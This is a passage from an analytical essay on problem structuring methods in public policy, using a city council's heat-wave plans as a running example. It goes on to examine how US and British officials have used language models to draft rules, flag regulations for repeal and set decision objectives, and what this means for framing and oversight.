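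The group looks for changes that are desirable and that the people involved would tolerate. Checkland calls the result an accommodation, an arrangement that people with conflicting interests can live with. Landlords and tenants' groups might both accept the visiting scheme while still disagreeing about who is to blame for the deaths.

### Cognitive maps and linked decisions

Colin Eden, a British management researcher, developed a form of cognitive mapping based on how individuals explain things. The analyst interviews one person at a time and writes their ideas as short phrases, joined by arrows that mean "may lead to". Many phrases include a contrast, because their meaning depends on the alternative the speaker has in mind. "Stay at home rather than go to a library" is a different concern from "stay at home rather than move in with a daughter". The chains of arrows run from things someone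 could do to the person's goals.

The analyst then merges the individual maps and takes the result to the group. On the merged map, the council's staff might notice a loop that none of them had described alone: air conditioning releases waste heat into the streets, which makes apartments hotter, which leads people to use more air conditioning. A list of options would not show this loop. But the map records people's beliefs, which may be wrong. Merging also gives the analyst some control over the framing, because the analyst has to decide whether a nurse's "isolated" and a police officer's "lives alone" are the same idea.

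John Friend and Allen Hickling's strategic choice approach is for groups that must decide soon despite much uncertainty. It grew out of research on Coventry's city council in the 1960s. Groups using it move back and forth between four kinds of work, which Friend and Hickling call shaping, designing, comparing and choosing.

In shaping, the group lists the decisions it faces and draws lines between those it cannot sensibly make separately. Suppose the council identifies three linked decisions about cool rooms: whether to use libraries or schools, whether to open them by day, in the evening or all night, and whether to staff them with employees or volunteers. In designing, the group works out which of the 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations are possible. If schools cannot open by day and volunteers will not work all night, four are ruled out and eight remain. The group then compares the eight on the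 effects that matter to its members.

The approach is most distinctive in how it deals with uncertainty. Friend and Hickling separate uncertainty about the world (how hot will the nights get?), about values (does the council care about illness as well as death?) and about other people's decisions (will the national government pay for insulation?). More research helps with the first kind, but only the council can settle the second, and someone has to ask the government about the third. An analyst who treats all uncertainty as a lack of data will commission studies that cannot answer questions about values or other people's decisions.

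In choosing, the group agrees on what to do now, what to find out, what to put off and what to do if things turn out differently than expected. The council could open three libraries in the evenings this summer and leave the housing rules until it hears from the ministry. It does not have to agree on one complete framing of the heat problem first. But putting off the housing decision may suit some people much better than others.

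### Questions about the boundary

These methods all depend on who takes part, and someone has usually settled that before the first meeting. The Swiss scholar Werner Ulrich addressed this problem with critical systems heuristics, a set of questions for exposing the boundary judgments in a plan. Ulrich and Reynolds (2020), in *Critical Systems Heuristics*, explain that every plan is partial in two senses: it covers only some of the relevant considerations and serves some people better than others.

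There are twelve questions, three for each of four sources of influence on a plan. People answer each question twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be. The answers below are for an imaginary plan to open cool rooms.

| Source of influence | What the three questions are about | How the plan is | How a tenants' group might say it ought to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who benefits, what the purpose is, how to measure success | It benefits people who can walk to a cool room, and staff count visitors | It should also benefit people who cannot leave home, and staff should count deaths |
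| Control | Who decides, what resources they control, what lies outside their control | The parks department decides, and housing lies outside its control | The council should decide, and use its powers over landlords |
| Knowledge | Who counts as an expert, what expertise counts, what gives assurance of success | Engineers advise, and last year's attendance gives assurance | Home-care workers should advise too, and someone should check indoor temperatures |
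| Legitimacy | Who speaks for people the plan harms but does not involve, what chance they have to express and free themselves from its assumptions, how people reconcile different worldviews | Nobody speaks for the tenants | Tenants should be able to question the plan before the commissioner signs it |

The first nine questions are about the people involved in a plan, and the last three are about people who are affected but not involved. Ulrich and Reynolds worked on a project with the Makushi people of Guyana, who are affected by many land-use projects but have no direct part in them. Tenants are in a similar position under the British government's guidance, which gives the public no role of its own in scoping an analysis.

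People outside a project can also use the questions, without technical training. td-net's *Emancipatory boundary critique*, a guide for researchers, quotes Ulrich's example of someone who hears about a new farming method and doubts that everyone in the region has the means and skills to adopt it. If some people lack them, the plan will serve only the others. An agronomist's knowledge of crops does not answer this objection. Similarly, a resident on the fourth floor of a building with no elevator can point out that a cool room helps only those who can manage the stairs.

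*Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (i2Insights, 2022) explains that once everyone can see how selective a plan is, choosing which boundary judgments to act on is a question of legitimacy rather than validity. Ulrich leaves that choice to democratic institutions and does not claim that the questions reveal the right boundary. This partly answers Rittel and Webber, who denied that social policy has objectively right answers, because people can still check whether a plan's boundary is visible and whether someone with a mandate chose it.

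### Asking why an objective matters

Ralph Keeney, an American decision analyst, thought people usually start with the options in front of them and work out what they want only when they have to choose. His book *Value-Focused Thinking* recommends working out what they want before considering the options. Each person first lists their objectives alone, so that the first speaker does not influence everyone else. A facilitator may ask what they would wish for if there were no limits, what is wrong with the present situation, and what other people affected might want.

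The group then asks why each item on the list matters. More cool rooms matter because they shorten the walk, which matters because more old people will come, which matters because fewer people will die. If the group can only answer that an item matters for its own sake, it is probably a fundamental objective, and the objectives that led to it are means objectives.

Each step along such a chain should bring in more options. In Keeney's example, the US Environmental Protection Agency could aim to reduce emissions of carbon monoxide, its concentration in the air, people's exposure to it or the harm it does to their health. An agency that aims to protect health can use any measure that reduces emissions, as well as others that don't. The questioning has to stop somewhere, or every decision becomes one about human welfare in general. Keeney's rule is that the options should include the main ways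 of influencing the objective. Dinner affects your quality of life, for example, but that objective is too broad for choosing what to eat, because most ways of improving it have nothing to do with dinner.

Keeney lists nine properties of a good set of fundamental objectives. The definitions here follow *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, in which Simon and Siebert used the properties to score objectives written by language models. The examples of failure are for the council's heat policy.

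| Property | What it means | How the council's list could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | It contains only objectives needed to find the best option | It includes staff training, which is the same under every plan |
| Controllable | The choice of option can affect each objective | It includes fewer heatwaves |
| Complete | It covers everything that might reasonably affect the choice | It leaves out illness that does not kill |
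| Measurable | Each objective has a clear measure | It includes "a resilient community" |
| Operational | People can get the information to assess the options | It relies on indoor temperatures that nobody records |
| Decomposable | People can judge results on each objective separately and then combine them | It treats cool rooms and opening hours as separate, though a closed room is worth nothing |
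| Nonredundant | It counts nothing twice | It counts shorter walks and also the deaths they prevent |
| Concise | It groups very similar objectives | It has a separate objective for deaths in each month |
| Understandable | Everyone concerned can follow it | It includes "lower wet-bulb exceedance" |

Means objectives cause several of these failures, as the examples of shorter walks and opening hours show. Even a list that passes every test leaves room for judgment, because, as Keeney points out, the choice of measure contains a value judgment. If the measure is deaths, preventing the death of a ten-year-old counts the same as preventing the death of an eighty-year-old, but if it is expected years of life lost, which he puts at 66 and 6, preventing the child's death counts eleven times as much. He also objects to weights stated without amounts. Saying that casualties matter five times as much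 as costs is meaningless without specifying how many casualties and how much money.

Clear objectives also help people find new options. Keeney suggests working out the best plan for each objective on its own, then for each pair, and looking for ways to combine those plans. Writing down their own objectives also gives council members some protection against a department that controls the options, because they can notice when no option serves one of those objectives. But the method assumes that people can say what they value. *Conflict Transformation and Management. From Cognitive Maps to Value Trees* (2023) cautions that identifying objectives and detecting values are distinct processes, so a network of means and ends may not show everything people care about.

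### Reading the problem back out of a policy

Carol Bacchi, an Australian political scientist, works in the other direction. In *Introducing the 'What's the Problem Represented to be?' approach* (2012), she starts with a proposed policy and identifies the problem it implies. If a government offers women training to improve their chances of promotion, the policy implies that they lack training. It does not suggest that anything is wrong with how employers choose whom to promote.

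Bacchi asks six questions about a policy, starting with what the policy implies the problem is. The other five concern the assumptions behind that view, its origins, what it leaves unquestioned, its effects, and how people have spread and defended it or could replace it. Analysts then have to ask the same questions about their own proposals.

On Bacchi's approach, each of the council's three plans for dealing with heat implies a different problem. The cooling centers imply that people have nowhere cool to go, the home air conditioners that they lack equipment, and the trees that the streets are too hot. None of the plans addresses the fact that many old people are alone, or that some cannot pay for the electricity an air conditioner uses. Even if the council compared the plans under every objective and discount rate it could think of, it would not have considered these problems.

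Bacchi's disagreement with the problem structuring methods is about what problems are. Rosenhead hoped to give decision makers an agreed framework for their problem. In *Problematizations in health policy*, Bacchi (2016) denies that problems exist outside the policy process before anyone defines them, and thinks that even writers who stress framing often slip back into assuming that they do. She criticizes the policy scholars Martin Rein and Donald Schön, who wanted to turn worries into orderly problems, and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who advised analysts to find problems "about which something can and ought to be done". In her view, wanting to make a problem manageable leaves less room to contest how a policy has presented it.

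She also looks for assumptions so familiar that policy makers do not notice them, as opposed to framings that somebody chose for advantage. A workshop can easily miss these assumptions. Landlords and tenants may both take it for granted that keeping cool is each household's own business. If so, they could reach a sincere agreement without ever discussing it.

In practice the two approaches overlap. Checkland described how an analyst can start with a change already under way and work backwards to the worldviews that would justify it, which is close to Bacchi's first two questions. Checkland then looks for an arrangement that people can act on, while Bacchi offers open-ended criticism and does not want it treated as a formula. A council that has to act before June has limited time to question its assumptions, but it could hold a workshop and then apply Bacchi's questions to the resulting plan.

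### The evidence that these methods work

Plenty of evidence shows that people use these methods, but little shows that the methods lead to better decisions. In the late 1970s, Woolley and Pidd looked for research on how analysts structure problems. They reported in *Four Views on Problem Structuring* that many senior figures in the field had written about their own careers, but they found little or no comparison of what analysts actually did.

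Much of the later evidence is similar. De Boer, Wardekker and van der Sluijs developed a guide to framing while working with Dutch regions and cities on climate adaptation (*Frame-based guide to situated decision-making on climate change*, 2010). In a Rotterdam workshop, participants came up with many practical measures by treating water as an opportunity for the city as well as a threat. The researchers conclude from their experience that the guide can be an eye-opener for decision makers. They may be right, but they designed the guide themselves, and nobody ran the same workshop without it for comparison.

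Kogetsidis (2025), in *Dealing with complexity*, reviewed 15 years of published applications and found that the main methods remain popular, though less so in the United States, and are often combined with traditional operations research. People other than its inventors produced some of the evidence on soft systems methodology, including 18 Australian studies from 1977 to 1987 that Checkland mentions. Continued use suggests that clients and analysts find something worthwhile in the methods, but it is weak evidence of better decisions because people are less likely to publish their failures.

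Checkland argued as early as 1972 that nobody could prove a methodology useful. If a user says it worked, the methodology's author cannot know whether an improvised approach would have done better, and if a user says it failed, the author can always blame the user. This argument is good for a single case but less convincing for many, because researchers could assign 50 councils at random to use a method or not, and the differences in skill would roughly even out. Deciding what to measure is harder. If one council goes on building cool rooms while another concludes that its real problem is housing, a count of visitors to cool rooms will favor the first. *Problem structuring methods in action*, a review by Mingers and Rosenhead, describes the continuing debate about how to evaluate success.

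In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in choosing a business school, a decision they had already made. The students then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a list of 28. The 62 who completed the task properly had listed 7.4 objectives on average, but they ticked 13.6. Of those, 7.6 had not occurred to them before they saw the list. Seventy-one percent had missed at least one of the five objectives they later ranked highest, and 10 percent had missed the most important one.

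People may tick an item just because it sounds sensible, which would exaggerate the effect. But on average, four of each student's ten highest-ranked objectives were ones the student had not thought of, so the added objectives were not all trivial. Keeney has an interest in the result, and a student's choice of school differs from a council's choice of heat policy, although the researchers found the same pattern among 12 executives setting strategy for a technology company. The study shows that people need help listing objectives and that a prepared list provides some, but not that the students would have chosen better schools. Whoever writes the list, whether an analyst or a language model, also influences which objectives people recognize as their own.

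Keeney's main recommendation is to start from values rather than options. Bond and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Leon, which found that people who did this produced a more inclusive picture of a decision than people who started from options. A more inclusive picture could plausibly lead to better decisions, but researchers have seldom followed decisions long enough to find out.

### Powerful people in the workshop

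In the early 1980s, the systems theorist Michael Jackson argued that soft methods depend on open debate, which unequal power prevents, so their results tend to suit those already in charge. A tenant, for example, may not say much about the state of the building with the landlord at the table. The criticism applies to most methods in which a group has to agree, because the people who know most about the problem often have the most to lose from speaking.

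Checkland responded by making power part of the investigation. In his Analysis Three, the analyst asks what a person needs to get things done in a particular organization. It might be expertise, a certain job, charm or membership of the right club. The idea came from Frank Stowell's research in an engineering company and an educational publisher. Checkland admits that the analyst needs tact, because in many places people lack the confidence to discuss power openly. He thereby concedes much of Jackson's point, since power presumably distorts the debate most in those places.

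Analysts can also gather views before the group meets. Eden's interviews and Keeney's separate lists both let a tenant raise an objective without defending it in front of a landlord. Checkland lets analysts decide who might count as an owner of the problem. When his team helped a community center in Liverpool rethink its role, they included the city's social services department, although nobody there had yet seen the center as an issue. These steps can widen the debate, but they give an unelected analyst some of the commissioner's power.

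Ulrich's method depends less on the workshop, because people outside it can use his boundary questions to challenge a plan. This works best where officials have to respond, such as at a public hearing or in court. A commissioner who doesn't have to respond can sign the specification without answering the tenants' questions.

Defenders of workshops can also point out that the usual alternative is a private conversation between a commissioner and an analyst. If a landlord dominates a workshop, other people at least see it and may object later. But a workshop can make things worse if, for example, three landlords and one frightened tenant agree that housing is not the problem. The council can then present that conclusion as the view of the people affected, which it could not do with a staff memo.

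## Where does AI now enter government policy work?

An official who needs a draft within days may well ask a language model for help, but is unlikely to hold a workshop first. US federal agencies have for years used AI for more routine work, such as translating documents, analyzing data and sorting public comments, according to the American investigative news organization ProPublica. In 2025 and 2026, officials in the United States and Britain also used language models, or planned to, for drafting rules, choosing regulations to repeal and reviewing funding requests. These tasks are closer to the final decision, and each requires a person or the model to choose how to frame the problem.

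### Drafting rules at the Department of Transportation

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with its own version of Gemini, Google's language model. The report draws on department records and interviews with six staff members. One employee recalled that at a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing a regulation. The next month the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said at a meeting, "We want good enough," according to notes of the meeting. He said a first draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and he wanted a rule to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, although complex rules can take years.

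In the demonstration, the presenter asked the audience for a topic, typed keywords into Gemini and received something resembling a Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, the public document in which an agency proposes a rule and explains why. One employee recalled that the text of the rule itself was missing, so the output was mostly explanation. In a real notice, this explanation is called the preamble. It contains much of the framing because it describes the problem, the agency's reasons for acting and often the alternatives it considered. The presenter reportedly called most of what goes into preambles "word salad".

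If the only instruction is a topic such as truck brakes, the model has to choose which problem the rule should address. It could write about poor maintenance, badly trained drivers or weak manufacturing standards, and each would lead to a different rule. Officials usually know more than the topic before they start drafting. A law may require the department to act, or crash investigators may have recommended a particular fix. Including this information in the prompt would leave the model less to decide.

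Much of this was still a plan. One staff member said the department had already used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration, but that rule had not been published. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" for AI drafting across the government. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted this, and one called it marketing.

The department has since adopted general rules for its staff in the *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). The policy is dated August 26, but its effective date still reads "JULY XX, 2026". When staff use AI for a final action document, a "qualified and responsible employee" must review and validate the results. This prevents staff from publishing Gemini's output unreviewed, but an employee could confirm every fact and citation in a preamble about brake maintenance without asking whether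 maintenance was the problem.

The policy also adopts a definition from federal law, under which an AI system works toward "a given set of human-defined objectives". This definition assumes that someone has settled the objectives before the system starts, but at the demonstration people had settled only a topic.

Careful review also takes staff, and by early 2026 the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Donald Trump's return to office, including more than 100 lawyers. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026), a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, argues that an agency should generate only as much text as its staff can properly review. Ascher thinks language models can usefully summarize research and argue against a proposal, but is very skeptical of plans to automate most of a rulemaking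 task. A 20-minute draft and a 30-day deadline would make it hard for the department to stay within what its staff can review.

### Choosing which regulations to repeal

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, wanted a language model to help decide which rules should exist. In July 2025 the Washington Post described a leaked DOGE presentation about a tool that would search for regulations the law no longer required. According to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*, agencies would use the tool to draw up lists in under four weeks, and DOGE would combine them into a "delete list" of 100,000 rules, half of all federal regulations.

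People set this goal before most agencies had looked at their rules. If a careful search had found only 30,000 obsolete rules, officials would have had to miss the target or loosen the definition of obsolete. The government's supporters can reasonably reply that voters had elected a president who promised deregulation, so the goal came from someone with a mandate. But the choice of which half to eliminate still depended on the criteria and on how the model applied them.

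The criteria matter because a statute may allow a safety rule without requiring it, and such a rule would fail the test of being required by law however many lives it saved. *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026), an article in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, gives different criteria. Citing newly released documents, it reports that the tool looked for rules that imposed costs on private companies, limited innovation or used race-based classifications. These are all reasons to delete a rule, and none accounts for the harm the rule prevents.

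An earlier tool at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) used a simpler measure. It produced a spreadsheet counting the words staff could cut from each rule, according to a Wired report quoted in beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*. Word count is a poor proxy for a regulation's burden. A ban can take one sentence, while the exemptions that make it bearable for small landlords may fill several pages. Cutting those exemptions would lower the word count but make the rule stricter.

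DOGE's own tool, SweetREX, ran mainly on Gemini. It was named after its developer, Christopher Sweet, who had recently been a third-year university student. FedScoop, a news site about federal technology, obtained documents describing how the tool was meant to work at HUD. It would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule, lawyers would review the recommendations, and agency staff would make the final decision. In the slides that HUD (2026) released, staff were told "You are in full control".

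Goodwin and Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, write in *FAR from the APA*, a critical account in Notice & Comment, that staff had to justify any disagreement with the tool in writing, so its recommendations counted as correct unless someone objected. If so, staff had the final say, but disagreeing took more work than agreeing. The presentation reported decisions on 1,083 sections of HUD's regulations. At ten minutes a section, one employee would need about 180 hours, or more than four working weeks, to read them. Objecting to a fifth of them, at half an hour each, would take another 108 hours. These times are guesses, but staff would face pressure to agree at almost any realistic figures.

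The arrangement also changed the default. A rule ordinarily stays in force unless someone makes a case for repealing it, but inside HUD, a rule that the tool marked for deletion would stay marked unless an employee made a case for keeping it. The public could still object later, since agencies generally have to publish a proposed repeal and take comments on it.

It is unclear how far these efforts went. Three HUD employees told the Post that the department had recently used the tool, and DOGE credited it in a presentation with "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. But HUD has not commented on whether it deployed SweetREX, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes unrestricted use of AI in rulemaking. The released documents show what DOGE proposed and how it instructed staff, but they don't show how many rules were eliminated as a result.

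A smaller but better documented case dates from 2025, when DOGE staff asked ChatGPT whether individual grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities fell under diversity, equity and inclusion, and told it to answer in fewer than 120 characters. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* recounts the episode, which a lawsuit over canceled grants brought to light. Officials had already chosen to target that category. Unless they also defined it, they left the model to decide whether, say, a history of a segregated school belonged in it. The question did not cover a grant's scholarly value, and the limit of about 20 words left little room for reasons that a reviewer could check.

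### Spending bids and a minister's questions in Britain

The British evidence on spending comes mainly from *The silent coup*, a New Statesman article by the journalist Will Dunn (2026). This Dunn is not the policy scholar who wrote about problem situations. He writes that officials used AI to analyze departments' bids for money in the June 2025 Spending Review, which set budgets for several years and was the first full review since 2021. He does not name the software, describe its instructions or report how closely ministers looked at the results.

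Comparing bids requires a common measure, and there is no obvious one for a new prison and a vaccination program. Even if the software only summarized each bid, it would have influenced which of a department's arguments reached the Treasury's decision makers. If it scored the bids for value for money, someone or something had to decide whether to count savings over five years or thirty. In the council's heat example, a similar choice was enough to move the money from air conditioners to trees.

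The evidence does not establish the New Statesman article's conclusion that foreign software now helps decide how much Britain spends on schools and hospitals. Analysis of bids is one input to a review that the article describes as a battle between cabinet ministers, and a minister who wants more money for housing is unlikely to give up because of an unfavorable summary.

Officials also told Will Dunn that an act of parliament contains text from a language model. In April 2025 some of them shared a Financial Times story saying the United Arab Emirates was set to become the first country to write laws with AI, and joked that Britain had got there first. They did not identify the act, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model supplied a definition that could decide court cases or only tidied up a clause.

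The public can read some of what Peter Kyle asked ChatGPT while he was Britain's technology secretary, because New Scientist obtained the records through a freedom of information request. Carrigan quotes the magazine's report in *How do government ministers use ChatGPT?*. Kyle asked why small and medium-sized businesses in Britain had been so slow to adopt AI, and ChatGPT listed ten obstacles. Among them were firms' poor grasp of AI, worries about ethics and regulation, and too little support from government or other institutions.

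The question already framed the problem by assuming that adoption was slow and asking for causes, so a list of obstacles was a natural answer. A plumbing firm that tried a chatbot and found it useless counts as a slow adopter, even though its decision may have been sensible. The third heading also implies a remedy, more government support, that Kyle's own department could provide. In Bacchi's terms, the problem is represented as something businesses and government lack, rather than something AI products lack.

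Kyle asked the question himself, and his job was to promote technology, so the model did not impose this view on him. A human adviser might have given him a similar list, and there is no evidence that the answer changed any policy. The exchange does show a minister using a language model at the stage of working out a problem's causes, before there is any analysis to commission.

Kyle also asked for definitions of antimatter, quantum and digital inclusion. Physicists agree on what antimatter is, but digital inclusion could mean having a broadband connection, being able to afford it, or knowing how to fill in a benefits form online. A minister who adopts one of these definitions has made a boundary judgment about whom the policy is for.

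Ministers have some reason to ask such questions themselves. A former senior civil servant told Will Dunn that ministers in the 1990s were "prisoners of their officials", who had a monopoly on advice. ChatGPT could easily provide the rival proposals that limit a proposer's power in Romer and Rosenthal's model, but a minister would have to ask it what his officials had left out, or whether slow adoption was a problem at all.

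### Does drafting leave the decision where it was?

Some scholars think the effects go well beyond particular drafts. In *A world model*, Amoore, Campolo and colleagues (2024) argue that generative AI is "shaping and delimiting" what people can know and act on in politics, even where no government has given it a decision to make. On their account, a model represents the world as patterns to be estimated from data, so something previously hidden can surface and become something to govern. They add that developers train the models for general use, and users then apply them to new tasks and data.

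Officials who wanted to know why small firms avoided AI used to have to consult an economist, a trade association or a survey, which raised the questions of whom to ask and what to count. Now an AI system can give them a fluent answer in seconds to almost any question they can type. Questions that need new evidence, such as what happened to firms that tried AI and gave it up, still take as much work to answer as before. Officials may come to ask more questions that AI can answer quickly and fewer that need new evidence, without anyone having decided that they should.

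Officials who favor these tools reply that people still make the decisions when AI writes the drafts. Simon Case, formerly Britain's most senior civil servant, saw no reason to resist a technology that could save a lot of time by writing legislation. HUD's slides and the Transportation Department's policy both keep a person in charge of the final document. Besides, ministers have rarely written the laws they sign. Civil servants, lawyers and contractors draft them, and Ascher points out that senior officials have always had to manage fallible subordinates.

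The reply is convincing where someone has made the framing choices before drafting begins. A transport official who knows which defect causes the crashes, which remedies the law allows and which one the department has chosen can use Gemini just to write up those decisions. The reply is less convincing where the drafters used to make those choices themselves. A rule writer with decades of experience may settle them while writing a preamble, much as CarCorp's staff did while dealing with missing data. If a model writes the preamble, the minister has the same authority as before, but the rule writer no longer plays that part in the framing. The linguist Emily Bender told Will Dunn, "Writing is thinking. Reading is thinking." If reading is also thinking, an official who reads a draft critically may still play some part in the framing.

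Critics sometimes overstate their case too. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* says the Transportation Department's models will reportedly make the decisions. In Zerzan's recorded remarks, which are about speed and quantity, officials still choose the subject of a rule. The idea that people will merely monitor "AI-to-AI interactions" was one official's prediction.

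In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist Broughel (2026) argues that if agencies' incentives stay the same, AI may give them better-looking justifications rather than better decisions. An agency that has already chosen to repeal a rule could ask a model for a preamble that makes repeal look like the obvious solution. People would then have made the decision, as the officials insist, but the model would have written the published problem statement to fit it. Agencies did this long before AI, but it took a skilled lawyer some weeks, and the lawyer might have objected.

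### Nobody has to say that they used it

All of these cases became public, but seldom because the government announced them.

| Use of AI | How it became public | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting transport rules | Staff spoke to reporters, who also saw records | The plan, and one unpublished rule |
| Reviewing HUD's regulations | A leak, then a freedom of information request | The procedure and instructions for staff |
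| Screening humanities grants | A lawsuit | The question that staff put to ChatGPT |
| Finding rules for the US Treasury to rescind | The Treasury's own report of its AI uses | The tool's purpose |
| Analyzing British spending bids | A magazine article | That officials used AI, but not how |
| Kyle's questions | A freedom of information request | Prompts and answers |

Only the lawsuit and the request for Kyle's records revealed what someone had asked a model, and both relied on legal rights to information. The Treasury's disclosure, which Ascher describes, was voluntary in tone and useful, but it listed the tools without identifying the rules on which staff used them.

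Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues in a forthcoming article that an agency's improper use of AI is hard to challenge in court. The abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). A challenger has to know that the agency used AI, but agencies do not acknowledge it in specific rulemakings, and readers often cannot detect it in the text. Courts also apply a presumption of regularity, meaning they assume that officials did their jobs properly unless someone shows otherwise. To overcome that presumption, a litigant would need evidence that the agency holds.

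Dooling accepts that AI and other outside helpers can legitimately assist with rules, but regards policy decisions as "human terrain". She also concedes that even before AI, the public did not usually know which employees worked on a rule or whether an interest group supplied some of the wording. In her view, this was tolerable while people could assume that agencies controlled the writing, but contractors weakened that assumption and AI removes it.

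Arguably, it shouldn't matter who wrote a proposed rule, because a court reviews the reasons an agency gives, whoever wrote them. Members of the public can also comment that a proposed brake rule ignores driver training without knowing that Gemini wrote the preamble. These checks are a safeguard for framing because anyone can read the problem statement and the alternatives. They work less well for options that never reached the draft, especially if the people affected don't read the Federal Register, where agencies publish their proposals.

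American law also governs how an agency reaches its decisions. Agencies may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend them to consider, and because courts are reluctant to probe officials' minds, they examine the process instead. Goodwin and Salem argue in Notice & Comment that if a model gave weight to an improper factor, the agency in effect did too, without any way of knowing it. In July 2026, Government Executive reported a similar warning from a panel sponsored by a coalition of groups that favor regulation. Lauren McFerran of the Tech Institute at the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, said that courts look for a rational connection between the evidence, the agency's reasoning and its decision. An agency that cannot reconstruct how its software got from the evidence to the decision may lose in court. She therefore expected that heavy reliance on AI could bring more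 judicial scrutiny rather than more repeals. The prospect of that scrutiny will restrain only agencies whose use of AI becomes known.

Records of AI use could close part of the gap. In August 2026 the US National Archives issued guidance that using AI does not automatically create a federal record (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*), so prompts count as records only in narrow circumstances. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies that fail to record their exchanges with AI in effect shield their decisions from oversight.

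DOT's policy is to destroy prompts and outputs after seven days unless someone has transferred them to the department's recordkeeping system. There is a case for this, since nobody archives every phone call or scribbled outline, and officials might avoid asking a model for objections to their own plans if every exchange became public. But under Zerzan's schedule, a prompt typed on day 1 would normally have been gone for three weeks by the time the draft reached the White House on day 30. Ascher recommends that anyone who reviews a model's draft also see the prompts, so that they can tell whether a question led the model toward its answer. At DOT, that would depend on an employee deciding within a week to keep the prompts.

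## What happens when a language model chooses the objectives?

If the council asked a language model for objectives for its heat policy, it would probably get about 20 readable ones within seconds. Simon and Siebert tested how good such lists are. They chose six published papers in which experienced decision analysts had worked out objectives for a government or another organization, on subjects including the evacuation of large buildings, cybersecurity and self-driving cars. For each subject, they gave two prompts to GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model. The simple prompt was a short request like one a layperson might type. The detailed prompt added Keeney's nine properties of a good set of objectives and told the model to leave out means objectives.

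The two researchers scored the twelve resulting sets from 1 to 7 on each property, and at least one author of each original paper reviewed the scores. The researchers then tried to improve the results for two of the subjects, cybersecurity and drug development, with better prompting.

| Property | Median of the 12 sets | Cybersecurity, before and after better prompting | Drug development, before and after |
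|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 6.25 | 5 → 6.5 | 6.5 → 6 |
| Controllable | 5 | 4.5 → 5.5 | 5.5 → 6 |
| Measurable | 5 | 4 → 5 | 6 → 6 |
| Operational | 5 | 4 → 5 | 6 → 6 |
| Essential | 3 | 2.5 → 5.5 | 4 → 5.5 |
| Nonredundant | 3 | 2 → 5 | 2.5 → 5 |
| Complete | 2.75 | 3 → 4 | 5 → 4.5 |
| Decomposable | 2.75 | 1.5 → 4.5 | 3 → 4.5 |
| Concise | 2 | 2 → 4.5 | 2 → 5 |

Most of the objectives were reasonable on their own, but they made poor sets. Neither list for evacuating buildings included the risk to responders, so a plan could score well on either list and still send firefighters into danger to save a few seconds. The theorem on omitted objectives shows that such a gap matters more once an optimizer uses the list. The lists also contained many means objectives. One list for self-driving cars included minimizing response time, which matters mainly because it makes the cars safer.

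The detailed prompt included an instruction to avoid this, but made little difference. It raised 15 of 54 scores, ten of them by only half a point, and lowered six.

The lists for energy decisions in the US Department of Defense were much more complete than most, scoring 6 and 5.5. Simon and Siebert suggest this is because the original paper took its objectives from public documents, which the model had probably seen in training. If they are right, a model's list will be most complete where someone has already published the objectives, so a city with an unusual problem will get less help.

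Keeney, who wrote the evacuation paper, reviewed both of the model's lists. He thought they were "better than most individuals could create" but that nobody should use either for a serious decision analysis. These judgments are compatible because the low scores come from a comparison with specialists, and the business students who missed about half of their own objectives would not have done well against specialists either.

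GPT-4o Mini is far behind the best models of late 2026, so its scores are a poor guide to what a current model would produce. Simon and Siebert also ran some of the prompts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2, and found broadly the same strengths and weaknesses, although Gemini gave shorter lists.

The better prompting combined two techniques. One gave the model Keeney's devices for helping people express their objectives, such as writing a wish list. The other gave the model a critique of its first list and asked for a revision, which requires someone who knows decision analysis. With both techniques, the lists shrank to six objectives and most of the weak scores rose a lot. The exception was completeness, which rose by one point for cybersecurity and fell by half a point for drug development. The techniques worked mainly by removing means objectives and duplicates, and did little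 to find missing objectives. A council would also find it hard to criticize a list for omitting something it has not thought of.

Simon and Siebert therefore recommend dividing the work into four steps:

1. People write their own list, and the model writes another. People should go first, so that the model's list does not anchor them.
2. People merge the two lists and keep only what is essential and not redundant.
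3. The model improves the wording of individual objectives, while people group similar ones and combine those that cannot be judged separately.
4. People check the whole set against the decision, and go back to an earlier step if something is wrong.

They demonstrate this on the defense energy decision, with a rough human list of nine objectives and a model's list of twelve. The merged list had nine, which they later cut to six. The merge dropped domestic energy jobs and political friction, which were only on the human list. That did no harm in a demonstration, but Checkland criticized the analysts who advised ministers for leaving out this kind of political consequence. People control the merge, so they can also lose objectives at that step. Nobody in the study used the procedure for a real decision.

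### Ranking households without a stated objective

An official may ask the model who should get help first without ever asking it for objectives. Homeless services in St. Louis face this question every day. Federal policy requires them to consider each household's vulnerability, and they use questionnaires to give each household a score.

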